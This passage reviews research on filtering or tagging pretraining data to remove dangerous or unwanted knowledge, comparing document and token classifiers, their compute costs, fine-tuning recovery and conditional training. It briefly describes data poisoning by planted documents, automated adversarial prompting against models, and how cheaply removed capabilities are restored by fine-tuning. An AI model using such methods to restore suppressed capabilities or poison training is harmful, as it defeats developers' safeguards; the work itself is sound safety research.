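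Adding the named-entity list did not consistently improve results. A list used in parallel can only add flags, so it can raise recall but not lower it. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful documents and the list catches 50%, together they catch between 90% and 100%, depending on how much they overlap. Chen and colleagues think the classifier already caught most of the harmful text containing the listed names. They therefore used the fine-tuned classifier alone.

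### How 2.9 points became 33%

At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Random guessing scores 25%, so they measured what was left of the model's lead over chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, which is the 33% that Chen and colleagues report. Subtracting the chance level is reasonable, but the absolute change is small, with the filtered model answering 29 fewer questions correctly out of every 1,000.

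Dividing by a lead of only 8.7 points also magnifies any error in the scores. If both scores were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. Chen and colleagues also seem to have picked the threshold after seeing results for several, which tends to favour a threshold where chance made the filter look good.

The filters in Deep Ignorance removed between 34% and 50% of the models' lead over chance on multiple-choice questions, so the two projects' results are closer than the raw scores suggest. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the agreement between two teams using different methods, but found it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. The two projects used different questions, though, and Anthropic ran no equivalent of the cloze test, on which the Deep Ignorance models fell to about chance.

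Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little weapons knowledge to lose. Llama 3.1 8B has far more, scoring 72% on WMDP's biology questions. The experiment can't show whether the same filter would remove a third of a stronger model's lead, or much less because that model could infer the answers from related text.

### Trading safety against science

The threshold was 0.939. Lowering it removes more text about weapons, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, which tend to get the next-highest scores because they resemble the target. Chen and colleagues found that losing this text was the main drawback of filtering too aggressively. They plotted the WMDP score against scores in chemistry and biology, and against general knowledge, mathematics, prose and code, at a range of thresholds. A developer can use these curves to decide how much scientific knowledge to give up for a given drop in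 dangerous knowledge.

A classifier run on the whole corpus needs a high threshold, such as 0.939, because harmful text is much rarer there than in a typical classifier training set. Deep Ignorance could use a threshold of 0.0105 partly because its blocklist had already screened out most of the harmless text.

At 0.939, none of the harmless tests showed a significant drop. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering appearing to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. For prose and code, Chen and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and calculated

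score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A score of 1 means no change, as it does for the multiple-choice tests, but the two scales aren't equivalent. If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the score would drop to only 0.95. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published, making the model a quarter smaller would raise perplexity by about the same amount.

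The published results leave out most of what another developer would need to estimate the cost of such a filter. Chen and colleagues describe the trained model only as medium-sized, and they don't give the classifier's size, the compute it used, the share of text it removed or its error rates on real documents. Without the share removed, readers can't tell whether the filter removed only a narrow set of weapons text or also a large part of the biology text, which the replacement documents made up for. They also left for future work how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or putting the information in its prompt.

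Anthropic's researchers also want to try filters that need no classifier. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training document affects a model's answers to particular questions. Using them would avoid defining harm in words, but it would tie the filter even more closely to the benchmark. Calculating a document's influence also requires a backward pass as well as a forward one, so doing it for every document with the full model would take about as much compute as training it.

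### Filtering in released models

Chen and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic used this filter on a released model, and the company's later documents don't make this clear. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union about Claude Opus 5, puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It mentions filtering and scoring to remove illegal content, but no weapons filter. In its reports on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists "deduplication and classification" among its data-cleaning methods but doesn't say what the classifiers detect.

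Anthropic treats all three models as capable of giving real help to a person with only modest technical training who wants to make an existing type of chemical or biological weapon. Any filtering it did was therefore not enough to rule that out. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists the safeguards it relies on instead, including classifiers that check conversations as they happen, vetting of users who need exemptions, and payments to people who find ways around the classifiers. Pretraining filters are not on the list, although one item is redacted. OpenAI has disclosed that it reused GPT-4o's CBRN pretraining filters for its open-weights model, in a model card passage quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

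Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect, which fits a drop of 2.9 points. Broader filters gave mixed results, and Wei expected that making a model truly unhelpful to an attacker would mean removing so much biology and chemistry that it would be much less useful to scientists. Models can also increasingly look up information missing from their training data. Wei gave no figures, so it is unclear whether better classifiers or more replacement text on harmless biology would have changed the outcome. Wei did not rule out filtering out subjects with little legitimate use, or papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

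## Scoring single tokens instead of documents: the medical-knowledge experiments

Wei objected that broad filters took out too much useful biology and chemistry along with the dangerous text. Some of that loss occurs because the filters delete whole documents. If a chemistry textbook has one page on nerve agents, the filter must either delete the whole book or keep that page.

Rathi and Radford (2026) scored every token rather than whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a document when part of it was filtered. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because even small models learn enough of it to show whether a filter works. Their definition of medical knowledge covered symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but not psychology, public health or non-medical biochemistry and genetics. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters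 from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages.

### Why a document is a coarse unit

Many documents contain small amounts of medical text. The token classifier found medical tokens in 77% of documents, and in 37% they made up more than a tenth of all tokens. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and still passed the filter. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. A document filter can therefore classify nearly every document correctly and still delete about one non-medical token for each medical one.

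Rathi and Radford tried two treatments for a flagged token. The first, loss masking, leaves the token in the text but drops it from the training loss:

loss = −Σ mᵢ × log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. If "inserted the catheter" is flagged in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and drove home", the model isn't trained to predict those three words, but they remain in its context when it predicts "and drove home".

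The second treatment, removal, also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the medical words. With masking alone, the model can still learn something about a word by using it to predict what follows.

### Labelling tokens with a larger model's features

People and language models can label whole documents fairly easily, but labelling millions of single tokens is much harder. Rathi and Radford got their token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as drug names.

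Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After Rathi and Radford dropped features whose descriptions fitted them poorly, 600 medical features remained.

A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. A token next to a medical one also counted as medical if any medical feature responded to it at all, and the program repeated this step until no labels changed. This captures whole phrases, so in "insert the catheter", "insert the" gets the same label as "catheter". Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and describe the labels as noisy.

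Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute. By the 2P rule, running a 9-billion-parameter model over a corpus once takes about 1.7 times as much compute as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it. The researchers therefore labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. The tokens came from a pool of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages.

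The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford trained two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. For each token, they joined the two models' internal representations into one list of numbers, h, and fitted a linear probe:

p(medical) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number by its weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not either language model.

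### How accurate the classifiers were

The validation set in the table has the same mix as the training data, while the test set has only web pages from FineWeb-Edu, the kind of text the filter would process.

| Classifier | F1, validation set | F1, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
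| Two-directional, 61 million per direction | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its pretraining text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same, 113 million per direction | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The same, 224 million per direction (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Document classifier on the final model | 0.922 | 0.941 |

Switching to two one-directional models raised the score on web pages the most, from 0.834 to 0.880. Adding papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, raised the score on the validation set, which is mostly papers, but slightly lowered it on web pages. Nearly quadrupling the size of each model then added less than two points.

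The low score for ModernBERT-large applies only to its use with a linear probe. Rathi and Radford did not fine-tune the encoder. Fine-tuning it, as O'Brien and colleagues did for Deep Ignorance, might have narrowed the gap.

The document classifier's F1 of 0.94 can't be compared directly with the token classifier's 0.89. The token score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, while the document score measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4's judgement of whole documents. F1 also depends on the share of positives, which may differ between tokens and documents. In addition, each error on a document affects hundreds of tokens at once.

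A fairer comparison would score both classifiers on tokens. Since only half of the tokens in flagged documents are medical, the document classifier's precision on tokens is about 50%. Even if it found every medical token, its F1 would be only 0.67.

### What token scoring costs

Rathi and Radford call filtering inexpensive at scale because the classifier's share of training compute falls as the trained model grows. The final classifier has two halves of 224 million parameters each, or 448 million in total. About two fifths of these are a lookup table for the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which needs almost no arithmetic. The other 270 million or so are used in computation on every token. Dividing that number by three times the trained model's size, as in the general formula, gives the shares of training compute below, which assume that the classifier reads each training token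 once.

| Parameters in the trained model | Final classifier, share of training compute | Classifier with 61 million per direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 5% | 0.6% |
| 7 billion | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The smaller classifier uses about an eighth of the compute, and its F1 on web pages is only 0.014 lower. Whether that matters depends on how sensitive the filter is to errors.

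Training the classifier's two halves also takes compute, but only once. Rathi and Radford trained them on about 80 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If the 1.8-billion-parameter model was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is 12% of its training compute, more than the scoring itself takes. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the same amount is a negligible share.

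On a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the final classifier would take about 5,700 H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. FineWeb-Edu's and Essential-Web's runs suggest that the real figure would be closer to three times that. A fast first stage would not have saved much compute here, because 77% of the documents contain at least one medical token. It could save a lot for a rare topic, though any first stage risks missing relevant documents.

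Token scores also take up more space than document scores. For 15 trillion tokens, one bit per token takes 1.9 terabytes, and a one-byte score, which would let the developer change the threshold later, takes 15 terabytes. The scores also work with only one way of splitting text into tokens. Rathi and Radford had to relabel their training data because Gemma splits words differently from the models they trained.

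A developer can't save much by filtering only the later part of training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford measured the filter's effect in compute. They estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's medical loss, then divided the filtered model's compute by that amount. At 1.8 billion parameters, the ratio was about 30 for document filtering and 7,000 for token removal.

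At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so dividing compute by 7,000 means dividing size by about 84. The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million, and the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to chat and asked them common health questions, with Claude Sonnet 4 grading the answers. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of up to 20, and document filtering cut it by less. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying and social media as causes. The document-filtered model mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong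 bacteria.

Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not change scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering harmed performance in non-medical subjects less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison at the Swiss university EPFL. They measured how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A larger rise means the model assigned a lower probability to the correct answers.

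| Model size (parameters) | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token removal | Biology, document filter | Biology, token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 |

Token removal again affected medicine about twice as much as document removal did, but it affected biology about twice as much too. For both filters, the rise in medicine was roughly three to four times the rise in biology. On this evidence, token removal takes out more of both subjects and separates them no better.

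That doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, because Glarou and Jaggi tested only one document filter, which removed 20% of tokens. They set token removal at 15% for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest, so part of the last jump comes from stricter filtering. A document filter strict enough to reduce medical knowledge as much as token removal did might have harmed biology knowledge more. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's loss measure can detect changes that multiple-choice scores miss in small models, so the harm to biology knowledge may be larger than Rathi and Radford's exam results suggest.

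Rathi and Radford tested the worry that a model that knows nothing about a subject can't learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that models learn to distinguish tokens they trained on from tokens they didn't. That would allow refusal of a whole subject but not finer control. Consistent with this, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

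### How long the gap lasts under fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on PubMed papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model altered by RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen topic. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The token-removal model therefore needed almost nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered model.

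Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the token-filtered one recovered after training on 230,000 tokens of PubMed text, only about twice the 100,000 that the document-filtered one needed. Both amounts are tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining. Some of that quick recovery may be the model adapting to the style of research papers. A developer who releases a model's weights shouldn't rely on token filtering alone to stop someone with suitable text from restoring the filtered knowledge.

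Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same weakness in models trained on protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, fully recovering the lost capability cost no more than about $80 of H100 time.

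Maiwald and colleagues also report that the tokens needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining tokens, grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank. Different pretraining budgets may explain part of the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, but when the budget grows with model size, a fixed amount of fine-tuning is a smaller share of it. In Glarou and Jaggi's token-removal models, recovery tokens rose by about 40% from the smallest model to the largest, while pretraining tokens rose ninefold.

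### What wrong labels do

To measure the damage from classifier errors, Rathi and Radford took the final classifier's labels and flipped a random share r of them, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. The classifier agreed with the autoencoder's labels on a share a = 0.89 of tokens, so the error rate after flipping is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

This is 11% with no labels flipped, and rises to about 15% with 5% flipped and about 19% with 10% flipped. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error.

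The first few points of added error removed much of the filter's effect, and further errors removed less and less. This is probably because a model learns the most from the first text it reads on a subject. When a filter lets through a few percent of medical tokens, the model already learns the basics from them, and doubling that share adds less.

Random flips only roughly imitate a real classifier's mistakes. A real classifier errs mostly on borderline tokens, such as terms that medicine shares with biology, while random flips also let through tokens from the core of the subject, so the test is too harsh in that respect. But it may be too lenient in another. Random flips let through isolated tokens, whereas a real classifier might miss a whole passage because it is in slang or another language, and a model probably learns more from an intact passage than from the same number of scattered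 words.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, saw a similar early drop when whole examples got past the filter. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. They had made the Spanish stories by translating the English ones, so they knew every story's correct label and could hide any share of the Spanish from the filter. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a small share got through, and a filter that missed 1% did clearly worse than a perfect one.

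They propose an alternative that tolerates missed labels. During training, text labelled as Spanish may change only a small, reserved part of the network, which the developer sets to zero afterwards. Unlabelled Spanish text can change any part, but it mostly changes the reserved part too, because that part already handles Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from slightly under a million tokens.

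This method doesn't reduce the amount of scoring, because it still needs labels for most of the target text. It also slowed learning of other subjects by 5 or 6% when Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For a large model, making up for that slowdown would take far more compute than a better classifier, so the method makes sense mainly where no classifier that fits the budget is accurate enough.

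### Trading precision for recall

Rathi and Radford argue that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets its threshold for very high recall and then trains a larger model. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 tokens are medical, and a developer runs the same classifier at two settings.

| | Moderate threshold | Very low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 40% |
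| Medical tokens left | 20 | 2 |
| Other tokens left | 760 | 480 |

The low threshold removes nine tenths of the remaining medical text and just over a third of the other text. A large enough model might make up for the lost non-medical text by learning more from each remaining token, but two medical tokens in every 1,000 may be too few for it to learn much medicine.

In models of up to 521 million parameters trained with loss masking, stricter thresholds moved the results towards high medical loss and low loss on other text as the models grew. They also lowered performance on everything at any given size, so the developer needs a larger model to make up for the poor precision.

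But Rathi and Radford ran this test with their best classifier at different thresholds, and a bad classifier may give some medical passages such low scores that no practical threshold catches them. Lowering the threshold also works better for medicine than it would for weapons. Medicine makes up a large share of FineWeb-Edu, so a strict filter removes a lot of medical text for each harmless token it discards. If only one token in 1,000 were on the target topic, a filter at the table's low threshold would discard about 400 harmless tokens to catch that one.

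A more accurate classifier avoids this trade-off. When Rathi and Radford set each token classifier in their accuracy table to remove 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones did more damage to the trained model's knowledge of medicine for the same damage to its knowledge of other subjects.

### Cheaper labels for the classifier

The autoencoder labels require a suitable trained autoencoder, and its features may not cover a specialised subject such as pathogen engineering. Rathi and Radford therefore tested coarser labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained a token classifier on these labels.

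Filters built from document-level labels were only slightly less effective than those built from token labels, although the gap widened as the models trained on the filtered data grew. Document-level labels probably work because their errors partly cancel out. The probe learns to ignore words like "the", which appear in medical and non-medical documents alike, but can still learn from words like "catheter", which appear almost only in medical ones. A developer who already has labelled documents could therefore train a token classifier without any new labelling.

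Labels from a weak classifier also proved usable. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on a very small language model, with 13 million parameters per direction, and used its predictions to label new text. They then trained a probe on the final 224-million-parameter model using only those labels. The new probe was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying documents. This may be because the same text yields many more labelled tokens than labelled documents, which gives random mistakes more chance to average out.

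This matters most for subjects where good labels are scarce. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but the developer of a frontier model has no stronger model to provide them.

### Larger models and the text that slips through

Filtering has had a larger effect on larger models in every model series researchers have tested this way. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 5 billion parameters with data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same widening for viral proteins.

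In both Rathi and Radford's experiments and those on proteins, the filtered models kept improving on the removed subject as they grew, but the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. A ratio of 7,000 describes how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one of the same size, not how much it knows, which is what matters for safety.

Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate classifiers. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents the attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. If the documents a filter misses work the same way, a filter with fixed recall becomes less effective with scale, because it misses ten times as many documents in a corpus ten times as large. The comparison is loose, since an attacker designs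 planted documents to teach a model one simple behaviour, while technical knowledge is spread over many documents that nobody wrote to teach a model.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge the related risk that sufficiently large models might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that get past the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in the prompt. Filtering would then become less effective as models grow, instead of more effective. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

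## Tagging text with reward scores instead of removing it: Korbak et al. and PaLM 2

A developer can keep flagged text and tell the model which parts are unwanted, a method called conditional training. Earlier researchers had put labels at the start of documents to control style or topic. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an alternative to filtering. They labelled each sentence as acceptable or not, and found that this worked much better than labelling whole documents.

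### How conditional training works

The developer chooses a reward function, R, which gives a segment of text a higher score the more acceptable it is. Segments are sentences or, in computer code, lines. Each segment xⁱ then gets a control token cⁱ in front of it, which depends on a threshold t:

cⁱ = good if R(xⁱ) ≥ t, and bad otherwise

The model trains on the tagged document like any other text. Training maximises

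log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence.

Suppose the reward is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, as estimated by a classifier, and the threshold is −0.01. A short forum post might come out like this:

| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Reward | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry leaves at nine. | 0.0004 | −0.0004 | good |
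| Only an idiot would take it. | 0.95 | −0.95 | bad |
| The bus costs less. | 0.0005 | −0.0005 | good |

The model learns to predict the insult after a "bad" token, and the remark about the bus after a "good" one, with the insult still in its context. When the model is in use, the software puts "good" in front of the text and sets the probability of generating either control token to zero, so the model can't switch to "bad" by itself.

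Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result with Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) × p(good | x)

When conditioned on the "good" tag, the model should produce ordinary web text, with each passage weighted by the chance that the scorer would approve of it. A model trained on data from which a filter had removed exactly the "bad" segments would imitate the same distribution, but the tagged model also learns from those segments.

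### Three tasks and six ways of training

Korbak and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of unwanted output. Every model had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

| Unwanted output | Scorer | Unit of the score | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Detoxify, a 124-million-parameter classifier trained on online comments | Probability of toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection |
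| Personal information | Scrubadub, which combines patterns for things like phone numbers with a recogniser for names | Items found per character | 1.95 million documents from the Pile |
| Badly styled Python code | pycodestyle, a program that checks code against Python's style guide | Violations per character | 1.5 million Python files |

They compared conditional training with five other methods:

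- Plain training maximises log π(x) on all the text.
- Filtering drops every document whose average reward is below a threshold, then repeats the remaining documents to keep the number of training tokens the same.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally. For each token in a bad segment it maximises α × log(1 − π(token)), which pushes the token's probability down.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log probability by exp(R/β), so better segments count for more.
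- Advantage-weighted regression uses R − V in place of R, where V is the reward that the model itself expects at that point. A segment then counts for more if it is better than expected.

The constants α and β set how strongly the scores affect training.

### What the tags changed

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for plain training and 0.0011 for conditional training, a thirteenfold drop. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. The two reward-weighted methods did little better than plain training, and unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity.

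To measure general ability, Korbak et al. had GPT-3, a much larger model, generate another 4,096 texts, and averaged log(p(x)/π(x)) over them, where p(x) is the probability GPT-3 gives the text and π(x) is the probability the small model gives it. A lower average means that the small model behaves more like GPT-3. Of the methods that used scores, conditional training was the only one that no other beat on both general ability and unwanted output in any of the three tasks. Filtering lost the most general ability in the personal information and code tasks.

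They also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with these average results:

| Training method | GLUE score, toxicity models | GLUE score, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

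The tagged models scored within about a point of the plain ones, roughly the variation between repeated runs. Tagging did worse on HumanEval, a test of writing working code. When models had 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, only filtering matched plain training. The tagged models' output was also somewhat less varied.

Two features of the experiment favour tagging. The filter removed whole documents, while the tags applied to single sentences, so some of tagging's advantage may come from working in smaller units. The same scorer also tagged the training text and scored the models' output, so a model could do well by learning the scorer's mistakes. For example, Welbl and colleagues' toxicity classifier gave text a higher toxicity score if it contained the word "gay", and a model trained on tags from such a classifier would get a better score by avoiding the word.

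To test resistance to attack, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write prompts meant to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, they gave it the most successful prompts as examples for writing more. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score was as low as a tenth of the plain model's. But every method's scores were still rising after ten rounds.

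Conditional training looks less effective on the prompts that drew the worst output from each model than it does on average. For toxicity, the plain model averaged 0.96 on its worst prompt and the conditional model 0.16. For personal information, the conditional model scored higher on its worst prompt than the plain model did, at 0.058 compared with 0.036. That prompt was a list of email addresses, so the model produced more of them just by continuing the list.

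### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Developers usually train on everything first and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. To compare this with tagging from the start, Korbak and colleagues took plain models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores only for the rest. On personal information, the model tagged throughout reached 0.0013. The best model that used the scores only for the last half of training reached 0.0018, and the best that used them only for the last tenth reached 0.0023. Attackers needed ten rounds against the model tagged throughout to match what they got from a fine-tuned model in one round.

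Adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made it worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. This put the shortest runs at a disadvantage, because 100 million is almost a third of the 330 million tokens in the last tenth of training. It mattered much less for the models fine-tuned on 1.66 billion tokens, but these also did worse than the model trained on tagged text throughout.

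This means that a developer who finds a fault in the scorer after pretraining has to train the model again to get the full benefit of fixing it, although rescoring the corpus takes fairly little compute.

### The threshold and the untagged text

Korbak and colleagues trained models with a range of thresholds and chose one for each task by weighing unwanted output against general ability. Tagging can use very strict thresholds because a stricter threshold only moves text from "good" to "bad", whereas a filter would delete that text. The toxicity threshold was 0.00056, so a sentence apparently counted as good only if its probability of being toxic was below about 0.06%. For personal information and code style, the threshold was zero, so a single detected item made the segment bad.

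With that zero threshold, even harmless sentences can get a "bad" token. Scrubadub's recogniser looks for the names of people, places and organisations, so it would probably flag a sentence saying that Marie Curie worked in Paris. The model would still learn the fact, but it would be less likely to state it when conditioned on the "good" token.

Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged. This slightly improved the match with GPT-3 and had almost no effect on unwanted output. They suspect that a model trained only on tagged text handles untagged text poorly.

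Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found a much larger effect from tagging documents with their web addresses. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained only on tagged documents scored 28.8% on ARC's harder science questions when the questions had no tag, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without tags. Leaving the tags out of the last 10% of training solved the problem. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) traced a similar weakness to short prompts. Models trained with tags were worse at working out from a few words what kind of text they were continuing, but they caught up on longer prompts.

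### PaLM 2 and partly tagged corpora

Google used toxicity control tokens in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. The toxicity scores for these tokens came from Perspective API, according to *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023). Google tagged only a fraction of the pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues cite the model's good results on toxicity as evidence that a developer need not tag everything. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* also found that PaLM 2's safety ratings of 12,700 texts correlated with Perspective's scores, and suggests that the ratings may have inherited the API's calibration errors.

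Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested a similar design at Nvidia in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They split the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. About 4% of samples scored 0.5 or more, and 35% scored below 0.1. The more successful of two versions put a plain-English label, such as a statement that the post is non-toxic, in front of 90% of the samples in each of these two groups, which left 65% of the corpus unlabelled. The other version put a number in front of the text and left 79% unlabelled.

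They then gave each model about 100,000 prompts and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Training and prompting | Reduction compared with plain training |
|---|---|
| Filtering out samples that scored 0.5 or more | 17% |
| Labels in training, non-toxic label in the prompt | 61% |
| Labels in training, no label in the prompt | about 7% |

This comparison is fairer than Korbak and colleagues' because filtering and labelling used the same units of text. The filtered model also trained on as many samples as the others. But the filter removed only the worst 4% of the corpus, while the non-toxic label marked only the cleanest third. A filter as strict as the label would have discarded about two thirds of the text. The method also depends heavily on the prompt. Without the label, the tagged model was more likely to produce toxic text than the filtered one (last row).

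### What tagging costs

Scoring compute follows the same formula as for filtering, (P / 3N) × (S / D). In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the scorer and the language model had the same number of parameters, so scoring took about a third as much compute as training. They argue that the share would be small for a larger model, since the scorer can stay small and run in low-precision arithmetic. For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, Detoxify would add about 0.04% to the training compute, or 2,600 H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. At the speeds of the quality-labelling runs, it would take closer to 8,000 GPU-hours. Scoring single sentences could be even slower, because GPUs process short inputs less efficiently.

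The tags can add far more compute than the scoring does. If sentences average 25 tokens, one control token per sentence makes the corpus 4% longer and adds about 4% to training compute, a hundred times what the scorer adds. One tag per 1,000-token document would add 0.1%.

Conditional training also limits how much compute a developer can save with a simple first stage. In Deep Ignorance, a blocklist let 82% of tokens skip the classifier, but a developer who tags text would have to decide how to treat those tokens too. The developer could label them all "good", but then everything the blocklist missed would train the "good" token. The developer could instead leave them untagged and treat them as neutral. Prabhumoye and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn the labels when most text has none, although they saved no compute this way because they scored every sample first.

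Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, saved compute by tagging only part of a corpus. They had a language model with 3 billion active parameters grade documents for quality on a five-level scale, and put each grade in front of its document. They then continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 106 billion tokens. With no grades, the model averaged 46.8 on eight benchmarks. Grading everything raised that to 53.2, and grading only the mathematics and code collections, 15% of the data, raised it to 53.1. By the 2P rule, grading everything takes at least 13% as much compute as the training, and grading 15% takes about 2%. The two graded models still differed widely on individual benchmarks. On the school word problems in GSM8K, the fully graded model scored 68.5% and the partly graded one scored 41.2%.

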